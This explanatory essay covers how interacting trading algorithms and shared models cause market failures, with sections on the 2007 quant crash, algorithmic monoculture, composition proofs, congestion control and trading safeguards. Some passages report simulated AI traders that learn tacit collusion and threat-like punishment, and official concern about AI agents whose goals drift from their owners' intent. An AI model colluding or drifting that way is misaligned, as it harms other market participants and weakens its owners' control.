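In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered their worst losses on record. They bought shares that the models ranked high and *sold short* (borrowed and sold) shares that the models ranked low. A general rise or fall in the market should have made little difference, because gains on one side would offset losses on the other.

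Andrew Lo and Amir Khandani, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The results below assume total positions of eight dollars for every dollar of capital.

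| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% | 0.0% |

The strategy lost heavily on two days when the market rose, so a general fall in share prices cannot have been the cause. Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large funds had closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. To close a position, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has sold short. This lowers the prices of the shares that similar funds own and raises the prices of those they have sold short.

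Because the funds had borrowed, those price changes led to further trades. A second fund with $100 million of capital might own $400 million of shares and have sold another $400 million short. If the first fund's trades lower the price of the shares it owns by 1 percent and raise the price of those it has sold short by 1 percent, the second fund loses $8 million. Its positions still total $800 million, but its capital falls to $92 million, so the ratio of positions to capital rises from 8 to about 8.7. To bring the ratio back to 8, the fund has to close $64 million of positions. Those trades move the same prices further in the same direction, causing losses at a third fund.

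Friday's rebound supports this account, because prices distorted by forced trades should recover when the trades stop, whereas prices that fell on bad news generally should not. The rebound also meant that a fund's losses depended heavily on whether it held its positions. A fund following the simulated strategy had lost about 25 percent of its capital by Thursday evening. If it kept its positions through Friday, it ended the four days down about 7 percent. If it closed them on Thursday to limit its risk, it locked in the full loss, and its trades added to the losses of other funds with similar positions.

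Competition had made the funds more alike and more indebted. In the simulation, the strategy's average daily return before borrowing fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, as more money went into the same opportunities. Funds could keep their returns attractive by borrowing more, but this made them quicker to sell after a loss.

Khandani and Lo later used records of individual trades in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data* (2011), and found signs that funds had begun to close such positions in July. They also concluded that some market makers began to withdraw on 8 August, which would have made each forced sale more damaging. In both studies, they inferred the funds' behaviour from prices and simulated portfolios, so it remains uncertain who sold first and why.

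Under the test used earlier, most of the losses came from interaction, because the later sellers would not have sold if the earlier sales had left prices unchanged. But the interaction depended on similarity, since the first sale would hardly have affected a fund with entirely different shares. The pattern has also appeared since 2007. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds in many government bond markets were using a lot of borrowed money for similar strategies, and that sales by such funds had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs.

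### A better algorithm with worse results

Firms often become more alike because they all adopt a tool that is better than what they had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can leave all the firms worse off, even without a crash or other shock. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop.

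In one model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and one of them, picked at random, chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or with an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's reviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, one of them excellent. A firm's reviewers rank them correctly half the time and at random otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 65 percent of the time and at random otherwise.

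| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that firm A hires the excellent candidate | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| Only A | 52.1% | 42.1% | 94.2% |
| Both | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.3% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses, but when both adopt it, both do worse than if neither had it. The damage occurs when the first firm overlooks the excellent candidate, because a second firm then finds her 75 percent of the time if it uses its own reviewers but only half the time if it uses the same faulty ranking.

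The general proof does not depend on these numbers. It starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it too or by keeping its own reviewers. A firm with reviewers does better if its rival also has reviewers, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Two firms using the algorithm would therefore both gain if they abandoned it together. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, this remains true, but neither firm will abandon it alone.

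This trap exists only when the shared algorithm's accuracy falls within a limited range, which is 60 to 75 percent in the example. Above that range, both firms gain from using it. The firms must also be competing for something scarce, since there would be no loss if both could hire the same person. Trading partly meets that condition, because the first buyer of an underpriced share uses up some of the opportunity. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled hiring, not markets, so their result is a reason to check for the same problem among traders, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is.

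### Traders with the same way of learning

Programs can also share a flaw in how they learn. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated markets in which several programs had more information about an asset's value than anyone else. The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. Other traders placed random orders, and a market maker set the price after seeing all the orders.

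In such a market, a large order from an informed trader earns more at a given price, but it reveals what the trader knows and moves the price against the trader. If several informed traders compete hard, their orders quickly push the price towards the asset's true value and most of the profit disappears. They share a larger profit if they all hold back, but the price then stays less accurate for everyone else.

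The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competition would have allowed, without any agreement, communication or instruction to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, the programs learned something close to a threat. If the price moved unexpectedly, suggesting that one program had traded too aggressively, the others responded by trading aggressively too.

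The second way works through a learning error rather than threats. When random trading is heavy, a large order can lose money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and may never place another, in which case the estimate stays too low. After a lucky large order, the program's estimate is too high, but it places more large orders and soon corrects the estimate. The programs therefore tend to settle on small orders. Dou and colleagues called this "artificial stupidity" and the use of threats "artificial intelligence".

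This second result is a common-cause failure, since all the programs make the same mistake for the same reason. They trade too little, which makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative without a crash like those of 1987 and 2007. A single competitor that learns differently might not have this bias and could then take much of the profit, so the finding is strongest for a market in which one method of learning has become standard.

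### How alike language models are

Trading firms now have access to language models, and only a few companies make the best ones. Using models from several companies may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. If models chose their wrong answers at random on four-option questions, the figure would be about a third. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models did so even when they came from different companies.

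However, results about wrong answers on a test may not carry over to trading, because the same model can trade in very different ways. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with a working order book and gave his language-model traders different strategies, information and starting wealth. The traders followed their strategies consistently. With suitable instructions, a model could act as a value investor, buying when a price looked low, as a trend follower, buying when a price had been rising, or as a market maker.

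Such variety can also make programs' orders offset one another. Suppose 100 programs all respond to one signal, which again accounts for 30 percent of the variance of each program's orders, but half of them buy on it and half sell. The shared parts cancel, and the standard deviation of the total falls to about 8, compared with 55 when all the programs respond in the same direction and 10 when they have nothing in common. With 60 programs on one side and 40 on the other, it is about 14. Varied instructions can therefore dampen swings even if every trader runs on the same model, provided that the traders stay reasonably balanced between the two sides. Variety did not prevent bubbles in Lopez-Lira's market, however.

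There is also some evidence that language models follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee ran a well-known laboratory experiment on herding with language models. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and decides whether to trade. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants had. But Hansen and Lee could make them herd by explicitly guiding them towards profit-maximising decisions, and real trading firms would probably give similar instructions.

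The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a more direct test in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also plans to study amplification under stress and test ways of changing the models' behaviour.

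Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described Logos as still in progress on 27 November, and the partners have yet to report results. The comparison with rule-based managers should be especially useful because the insurers of 1987 were also rule-based. If language models are correlated, it would matter greatly whether they are more correlated than the programs they might replace.

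### Official warnings and present use

Bank of England officials have become more concerned about this over the past two years, although they do not think the danger has arrived. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, gave an early warning in 2024. In a speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that deep-learning trading programs could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated" and that some might learn to amplify shocks. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

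Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in his speech *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises his concerns as collusion among autonomous trading agents, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity. The simulations by Dou and colleagues provide some support for the concerns about collusion and liquidity. The concern about volatility depends more on whether agents respond alike when prices fall, which those simulations did not examine.

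In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a charge from members of parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It was already planning tests focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals have drifted from what their owners intended. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for such a case.

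The Financial Policy Committee pointed out in November 2026 that this can happen without any drift in goals. It was discussing agents that move money for consumers as well as agents that trade. Even if every agent did what its user wanted, similar responses to the same news could speed up withdrawals from banks or shifts between investments, leaving firms and authorities less time to react. A sensible instruction such as "keep my savings where they are safest" could have this effect if millions of people gave it to similar agents.

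For now, firms seem not to use autonomous AI for most of the decisions that could cause such a crisis. Breeden, citing a review by an industry standards body, said that trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Financial Policy Committee also judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. An October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which also regulates British finance, is more detailed. Business Quarter reports these shares of the firms that completed the full survey.

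| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people still control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures are reassuring about broad autonomy, but less so about the risk of many firms acting alike. The insurers' models in 1987 had very little autonomy. They calculated how much to sell, and people often placed the orders. An agent that only gives advice can still produce a rush to sell if many firms receive the same advice and follow it. The survey also covers many kinds of financial firms, so the 46 percent whose agents can act within restrictions may include many that use them for customer service or paperwork.

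To estimate the danger, a regulator would need to know how many firms depend on the same models and how similarly their agents respond to the same events. The number of firms will be easier to find out from 18 March 2027, when British regulators will require financial firms to report which outside suppliers they depend on. The Bank of England expects these reports to help it identify services whose failure would affect many firms at once, as recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft did. The reports will not show how two firms' agents would trade on the same bad news, because that also depends on the instructions each firm has given them.

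## When safe parts make a safe whole

A trading firm can test its own agent on bad news but cannot see how other firms' agents will trade on the same news. Programmers who build large systems from separately written parts have a similar problem, because each part works properly only if the others behave in certain ways. They have worked out when checking each part separately is enough, and their conditions help explain why it was not enough in the market cases.

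### Promises and assumptions

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component makes a promise that it must keep only as long as its environment, including all the other components, satisfies an assumption. The dealer in the opening example in effect promised to keep buying within 20 cents of the best price, assuming that nobody would use up its best offer. The whole is safe only if the components' promises together ensure that all their assumptions hold. In the example they did not, because the fund's program sold 200 shares at a time and the dealer's best offer was for exactly 200.

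An argument that the whole is safe because its parts meet stated conditions is a *compositional guarantee*. Abadi and Lamport (1993), two computer scientists, gave a very general one in *Composing Specifications*. Suppose component i promises property Mᵢ under assumption Eᵢ, and the whole system should have property M as long as the outside world satisfies E. Their principle has three conditions:

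1. If every component delivers its Mᵢ, the whole system has M.
2. If the outside world satisfies E and every component delivers its Mᵢ, then every assumption Eᵢ holds.
3. Each component delivers its Mᵢ whenever its Eᵢ holds.

A component's owner can check condition 3 without help, by testing the component with inputs that satisfy its assumption. Checking conditions 1 and 2 requires someone who knows every component's promise and assumption, and a market usually has no such person.

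Knight's order router broke condition 3 because it did not keep its promise to stop once an order was full. The fund's and the dealer's programs both worked, but the fund's selling violated the dealer's assumption, which broke condition 2. Pricing programs that settle at high prices may meet both of these conditions and still overcharge customers. Every program can earn the profit its owner wanted, but no program's promise covers what customers pay, so condition 1 fails.

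Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption does not constrain the environment. A keyboard's designers may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard cannot stop anyone from doing so. Likewise, the dealer could assume that no heavy seller would arrive but could not keep one out.

### When two programs rely on each other

The three conditions are not always sufficient, because the reasoning can be circular. *A Logical View of Composition* gives the simplest case. One program delivers A if it receives B, and another delivers B if it receives A. The principle concludes that together they deliver both, which is only sometimes true.

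Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two connected devices. The first never sends a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and the second never sends a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. Neither number ever appears, as the principle predicts. But if the requirement is instead that each device eventually sends its number if it eventually receives the other's, both may wait forever without sending anything. Each still meets its requirement, because it never receives the other's number. Market makers that had paused could get stuck in the same way if each planned to return once the others had.

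The "never" version works because a "never" promise that fails must fail at some first moment. Until then both promises have held, so both assumptions have held too, and nothing has caused either device to break its promise. An "eventually" promise has no such first moment, because a device that has not yet sent its number can always send it later.

Computer scientists call "something bad never happens" a *safety property* and "something good eventually happens" a *liveness property*. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under some technical conditions, circular reliance between components is sound if all the assumptions are safety properties. The components' guarantees may include liveness properties, and usually should, because a component that does nothing, such as a selling program that never sells a share, satisfies every safety property.

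Under the original formulation, a component met its specification even if it broke its promise on Monday, as long as its environment broke the assumption on Tuesday. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport closed this loophole by requiring the promise to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

The fund and the dealer could have relied on each other safely with slightly different rules. Suppose the fund never sells more than 100 shares a minute as long as the dealer's best offer stays in place, and the dealer restores that offer to 200 shares every minute as long as nobody has used it up. Each rule satisfies the other's assumption, and the fund sells its 800 shares at $99.90 in eight minutes. This works only if everyone else together sells the dealer fewer than 100 shares a minute. This is assumption E, about the outside world, and neither owner can guarantee it in a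 market that anyone may enter.

### A limit on the loop gain

The *small-gain theorem* lets control engineers use the properties of individual components to guarantee the stability of a loop in which they react to each other. The theorem goes back largely to Zames (1966). *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* derived conditions for stability from loop gain, among other things. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) state the theorem in *Input–Output Stability*. A component has a finite gain g if its output is never more than g times the size of its input. If two components in a loop have finite gains whose product is less than one, the loop also has a finite gain, so limited disturbances from outside have limited effects.

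The proof takes little more than school algebra. Let d be the size of an outside disturbance to the first component, and let y₁ and y₂ be the sizes of the two outputs. Then y₁ ≤ g₁(d + y₂) and y₂ ≤ g₂y₁. Substituting for y₂ gives

y₁ ≤ g₁d + g₁g₂y₁, and so y₁ ≤ g₁d / (1 − g₁g₂)

The last step works only if g₁g₂ is less than one. For the two booksellers, the calculation takes two lines:

profnath's gain is g₁ = 0.9983 and bordeebook's is g₂ = 1.270589

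g₁g₂ ≈ 1.268, which is more than one, so the theorem gives no guarantee

Each seller's program was stable by itself, since it turned any ordinary price into another ordinary price. As Teel and colleagues point out, stable components can still form an unstable loop. A loop can also be stable when one of its components would be unstable alone, because another component can sometimes steady it.

Applying the theorem requires only one number for each component, so owners can keep the rest of their code private. But they still have to agree on how to divide the permitted gain. With profnath pricing at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, bordeebook could have charged at most about 0.17 percent more than profnath under that limit, far less than its usual 27 percent. In the Flash Crash, the loop gain was 0.09 times the volume created by each contract sold. The fund company chose the 0.09, but the volume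 depended on other firms' reselling, so the company could not have checked the loop gain in advance.

A system can also meet the condition and still produce a bad outcome. Two sellers who keep undercutting each other have a loop gain below one, so their behaviour is stable under the theorem even as their prices slide towards zero. The theorem also doesn't account for the direction of a reaction, so a loop can fail the condition even though it would settle because one component opposes the other's changes.

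### What each program relied on

As far as anyone knows, none of the owners in the market cases wrote down such an assumption, so the assumptions in the table are inferred from how the programs worked.

| What each component assumed | What broke the assumption | Could its owner have tested for this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Each bookseller's program: the rival's price was a sensible guide | The rival's price was a multiple of its own | Partly, by trying the program against several plausible rivals |
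| RepricerExpress users' shops: the software would respect their minimum prices | A fault in the software | The vendor could, but the shops probably could not |
| The large seller's program, 6 May 2010: high volume meant plenty of buyers | Fast traders resold the same contracts to one another | No, because past data could not show how others would react to this sale |
| Share market makers' programs, 6 May 2010: other firms would trade while one paused | Many firms paused at about the same time | No, because this depended on rivals' private rules |
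| Knight's Power Peg: a working counter would tell it when to stop | Knight moved the counter in 2005 | Yes, because Knight owned both parts |
| Portfolio insurers' models, October 1987: someone else would buy | Other insurers had to sell under the same rule | No, because this depended on how much others had insured |
| Quantitative funds' models, August 2007: a fund could close its positions near current prices | Similar funds were closing the same positions | No, because rivals kept their holdings secret |

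Knight is the only clear "yes". The other owners could at most have imagined how their assumptions might fail. This would have been easy for the booksellers, who could have found the spiral with a few lines of arithmetic, and much harder for the quantitative funds.

Narrowness is a guarantee about a program's own actions, so it belongs in condition 3 and an owner can check it alone. Plans to assemble AI services from bounded parts use the same advantage. But the guarantee doesn't cover the effects of those actions, so it helps the rest of the system only if it secures something that other components rely on. Narrowness can even harm the rest of the system. High-frequency traders kept small holdings, which made each firm's program safer for its owner but left these firms unable to absorb the sale on 6 May.

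### Whether accidents are inevitable

Leveson concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system and that someone has to control it at that level. Even a reliable system may be unsafe. For example, a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing poison into the surrounding area. In the terms of the composition principle, the promise to the plant's owner is met, but it does not cover the neighbours.

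Leveson also warns that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people look for savings under competitive pressure. An assumption that was true when the owner tested a component may therefore become false even if the component stays the same. The quantitative funds, for example, borrowed more as their returns fell, which made them quicker to sell. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson adds that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an incomplete view of what causes accidents.

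Perrow was more pessimistic. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local problem grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Interactive complexity keeps people from predicting how a fault will spread, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work it out. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take more risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber seal that failed in 1986. The backup failed too, and confidence in it had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

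Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick objected that some organisations do dangerous, complicated work for long periods with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of electricity grids, among others. *Organizing for Reliability* describes such organisations as complex and under time pressure, yet nearly free of errors in the best cases. The researchers credited habits such as constant attention to possible failures, reluctance to accept simple explanations and willingness to defer to people with the most experience.

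Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow's categories predict accident rates poorly. He put nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but none had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years. He put manufacturing in the lowest-risk group, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly by how often it failed.

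Leveson and colleagues argue that the objection based on reliable organisations has a similar weakness, because most of those systems were not tightly coupled. For example, researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a plane in many ways. Spare time and space may therefore explain the good safety records as much as good habits do.

In markets, the research on reliable organisations applies mainly within a single firm. An organisation that constantly watched for possible failures would probably have read Knight's 97 error e-mails. But the aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers in that research had managers who could set common priorities, and no one could do this for Waddell & Reed and the fast traders. Perrow's two properties therefore still help describe how a market can fail, though they do not show that failure is inevitable.

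Designers can loosen the coupling, but Leveson and colleagues note that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Similarly, if exchanges made it hard to trade between futures and shares, a fall in one would spread more slowly to the other, but their prices would also drift apart on ordinary days.

### How Internet traffic came under control

The Internet is the best example of how separately owned programs can share a resource without eventually wrecking it. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. This was the first of a series of what engineers called congestion collapses. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) explained the problem and the remedy he had developed with Mike Karels.

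Computers send data in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which governs most of these exchanges, the sender resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out. The usual timers allowed for too little variation in delay. Once a network was more than about 30 percent busy, senders began to resend packets that were late but not lost, even though every computer was following the protocol. The copies lengthened the queues, which delayed more packets and caused more resending, as in the model of a server overwhelmed by repeated requests.

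Jacobson's central idea was that a sender with a full allowance of packets in transit should add a new one only when an acknowledgement shows that an old one has left the network. This regulates the flow automatically, because acknowledgements cannot arrive faster than the slowest link carries packets. He also made the timer allow for variation in delay, and made new connections start with a single packet and speed up gradually.

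Senders also had to find out how much traffic a link could carry. Jacobson used lost packets as the signal. On most paths, damage destroyed fewer than 1 percent of packets, so a loss probably meant that a queue had overflowed. Each sender has a *window*, the number of packets it may have in transit. In every round trip, it changes the window as follows:

no packet lost: new window = old window + 1

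packet lost: new window = old window ÷ 2

Jacobson used a simple model to explain why the cut has to be so sharp. The queue in each period equals the normal load, N, plus γ times the previous period's queue, where γ accounts for leftover traffic and the resending it causes. This γ is a loop gain, and if it exceeds one, the queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. The increase has to be small because a link is easy to overload and slow to recover.

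The two rules also tend to equalise shares. Suppose two senders share a link that drops packets from both whenever their windows add up to 32. After each loss, both senders halve their windows, then increase them by one packet per round trip.

| When the link is full | Sender A's window | Sender B's window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Second time | 20 | 12 | 8 |
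| Third time | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Fourth time | 17 | 15 | 2 |

Equal increases leave the difference unchanged, and each halving cuts it in half. The senders never communicate and don't need to know how many others are using the link.

Jacobson tested the new software on four pairs of machines sharing one link between the two sites. With the old software, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats. One connection got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5 and the last got 0.5, and roughly a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the senders used the whole link. Two connections got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5. Jacobson traced this gap to older software on two of the receiving machines.

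This success depended on conditions that trading programs mostly lack. Every sender received a signal of overload from the network, and the response to that signal reduced the load. The large seller's program in the Flash Crash responded to trading volume, a much worse signal because the program's own sales could raise the volume and lead it to sell faster. Slowing down also does little harm to a file transfer, which finishes later, whereas a trader who waits while prices fall may get a worse price. Most senders also followed compatible rules, because Jacobson and Karels put their algorithms into widely used Berkeley software and standards later required congestion avoidance in TCP.

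### Where congestion control breaks down

Jacobson recognised that senders could keep total traffic within a link's capacity but could not ensure that each sender got a fair share. The information needed to ensure this was available only at the *gateways*, the machines where different senders' traffic meets.

*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) explains that fair sharing also depends on everyone using compatible rules. A software company could advertise a "faster TCP" that backed off less, and its competitors might do the same until nobody backed off at all. Some web browsers had already gained an advantage by opening several connections at once, without changing the protocol. If every connection gets an equal share of a link, a browser with four connections gets four-fifths of the link when sharing it with a browser that has one. A web standard later advised browsers to keep no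 more than two connections to any server.

Some programs ignore lost packets. In a simulation that Floyd reports, three ordinary TCP connections share a link with a stream from one such program. The stream's receiver is on a slow line that can carry only about 9 percent of the shared link's capacity, so sending faster than that doesn't get more data to the receiver. All figures below are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

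| Stream's sending rate | Stream's data delivered | TCP data delivered | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 65.7 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The stream has one narrow task, sending packets to one receiver, and it never delivers more than 8.4 percent of what the shared link could carry. It still crowds out nearly all the useful traffic, because its packets use up the shared link before the slow line discards them. The TCP connections lose even more capacity because they reduce their sending rates in response to congestion. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* therefore argues that gateways should identify such streams and restrict them when links are crowded.

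A less obvious problem arises when two well-behaved methods share a link. CUBIC, long the standard method in Linux, cuts its window by 30 percent after a loss. Google's BBR instead estimates the link's capacity and the delay on an empty path, and uses both to decide how much to send. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) found in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* that the two often take turns crowding each other out.

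1. If BBR has seen no lower delay for ten seconds, it almost stops sending for a fifth of a second so that the queue can empty, and measures the delay again.
2. CUBIC keeps sending. If its window is large, the queue does not empty and BBR measures too long a delay. In one experiment, the estimate was 34 percent too high.
3. BBR then keeps too many packets in transit, which causes losses, and CUBIC backs off.
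4. By a later measurement, CUBIC's window is small enough for the queue to empty. BBR gets the delay right and sends less, so CUBIC grows again until it spoils another measurement.

BBR's measurement assumes that the queue empties when BBR cuts its sending rate, but CUBIC isn't designed to let that happen. In experiments with ten senders, the BBR senders always got more than their share of bandwidth, especially when they were in the minority. Scherrer and colleagues calculate that practical networks often meet the conditions for these swings. Newer versions of BBR reduce the swings, but with some loss of fairness or slower adaptation by senders. The damage is much milder than in 1986 because the link keeps carrying data, and the problem is mostly how bandwidth is divided among senders.

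Even when everyone on a network uses CUBIC, long queues can cause delays, a problem its designers did not solve. CUBIC sends faster and faster until a queue overflows, and many routers have room for very long queues. Duke and Fairhurst explain in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the current guidelines of the Internet's main standards body, that this delays everyone on the link, including people on video calls. The network avoids collapse, as intended, but the rules that senders follow do not guarantee short delays.

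The guidelines call for testing a new method both alone and in competition with standard ones. The standards body cannot enforce this, and both CUBIC and BBR were in wide use before it had finished reviewing them. But both are part of Linux, whose code is public, so anyone can run them on the same link and see how they interact. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so nobody can run the equivalent test for a new trading algorithm.

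## Safeguards in the component, the market and the rules of trading

Nobody can test all of a market's secret programs together, so firms and regulators rely on safeguards in the individual programs, the market and the rules of trading to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

| Where the safeguard acts | Examples | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one firm | Price checks, position limits, kill switches | The firm's own orders and holdings |
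| In the shared market | Price bands, pauses, halts, cancelled trades | Everyone's orders and prices on the exchange |
| In the rules of trading | Auctions at fixed intervals | A change in what traders can profit from |

### Checks inside the firm

A *price sanity check* rejects prices outside a set range, and its effect depends on how the owner sets that range. The price of the fly book on Amazon rose about 27 percent a day to $23.7 million. A fixed maximum would have stopped the rise, but a check that rejected only daily changes above 30 percent would have allowed all of it.

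A *position limit* caps how much a firm or customer may hold. To prevent a breach, the check must count waiting orders as well as completed trades. For example, a customer with a $10 million limit, $7 million of shares and $2 million of waiting buy orders can order at most another $1 million. If a broker runs a separate check for each of five exchanges, the same customer could buy up to $50 million. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff told brokers to coordinate such separate checks.

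A *kill switch* cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A person or another program still has to decide when to use it, and stopping can leave the firm with one trade but not the second trade meant to offset it.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, made several of these checks compulsory. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applied it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

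- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required controls when Knight's router ran for 45 minutes without an automatic stop, so a legal duty to have controls does not ensure that they work. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the SEC also objected to Knight's annual certificate because it said that Knight had "processes" for complying but not that its controls complied.

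Checks like these are much better suited to component failures than to interaction failures. The SEC staff confirmed that the rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts, so it would not have applied to the large E-mini sale in the Flash Crash. Even a similar rule for futures might have let the sale through, because the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts. Each broker also chooses its own limits and sees only its own part of a customer's trading.

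A firm's safeguard can even contribute to an interaction failure, as the share dealers' automatic pauses did in the Flash Crash.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), an input error created a basket worth $444 billion instead. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm.

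The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains how so much of the order got through. The order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override the soft blocks without reading the rest. No hard block limited the total value of a basket. A limit of even $1 billion, 17 times the intended sale, would have stopped the whole order.

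The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was less than 1 percent of what it had received but 24 times the intended amount. European share prices fell sharply, and Stockholm's main index was briefly down about 8 percent. The London market was closed for a public holiday, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual.

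The algorithm's slow pace may have prevented more damage than the alerts did, because it gave people time to notice the error. This worked because someone could cancel the order and the algorithm did not speed up in response to its own trading, which the seller's program may have done in the Flash Crash. The financial news service FIN (2024) reports that British regulators fined the firm more than £60 million for failures in its trading systems and controls between April 2018 and May 2022.

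### Price bands for single shares

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced trading pauses that began only once a trade had moved a share's price by 10 percent. One mistaken trade could therefore trigger a pause, as happened with Washington Post Company shares in June 2010. From April 2013, exchanges replaced these pauses with *limit up-limit down* bands, which prevent trades outside a moving price range.

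The middle of the range is the *reference price*, usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares above $3, the normal band is 5 percent either way. If the reference price is $40, trades can take place only between $38 and $42. A heavy seller would then meet the band in stages:

1. A large market order uses up the buy offers at $39.50 and $38.40. The next offer is at $36, so the exchange cannot match the rest of the order with it.
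2. If shares are now on offer at $38 and no buyer takes them, a 15-second countdown starts.
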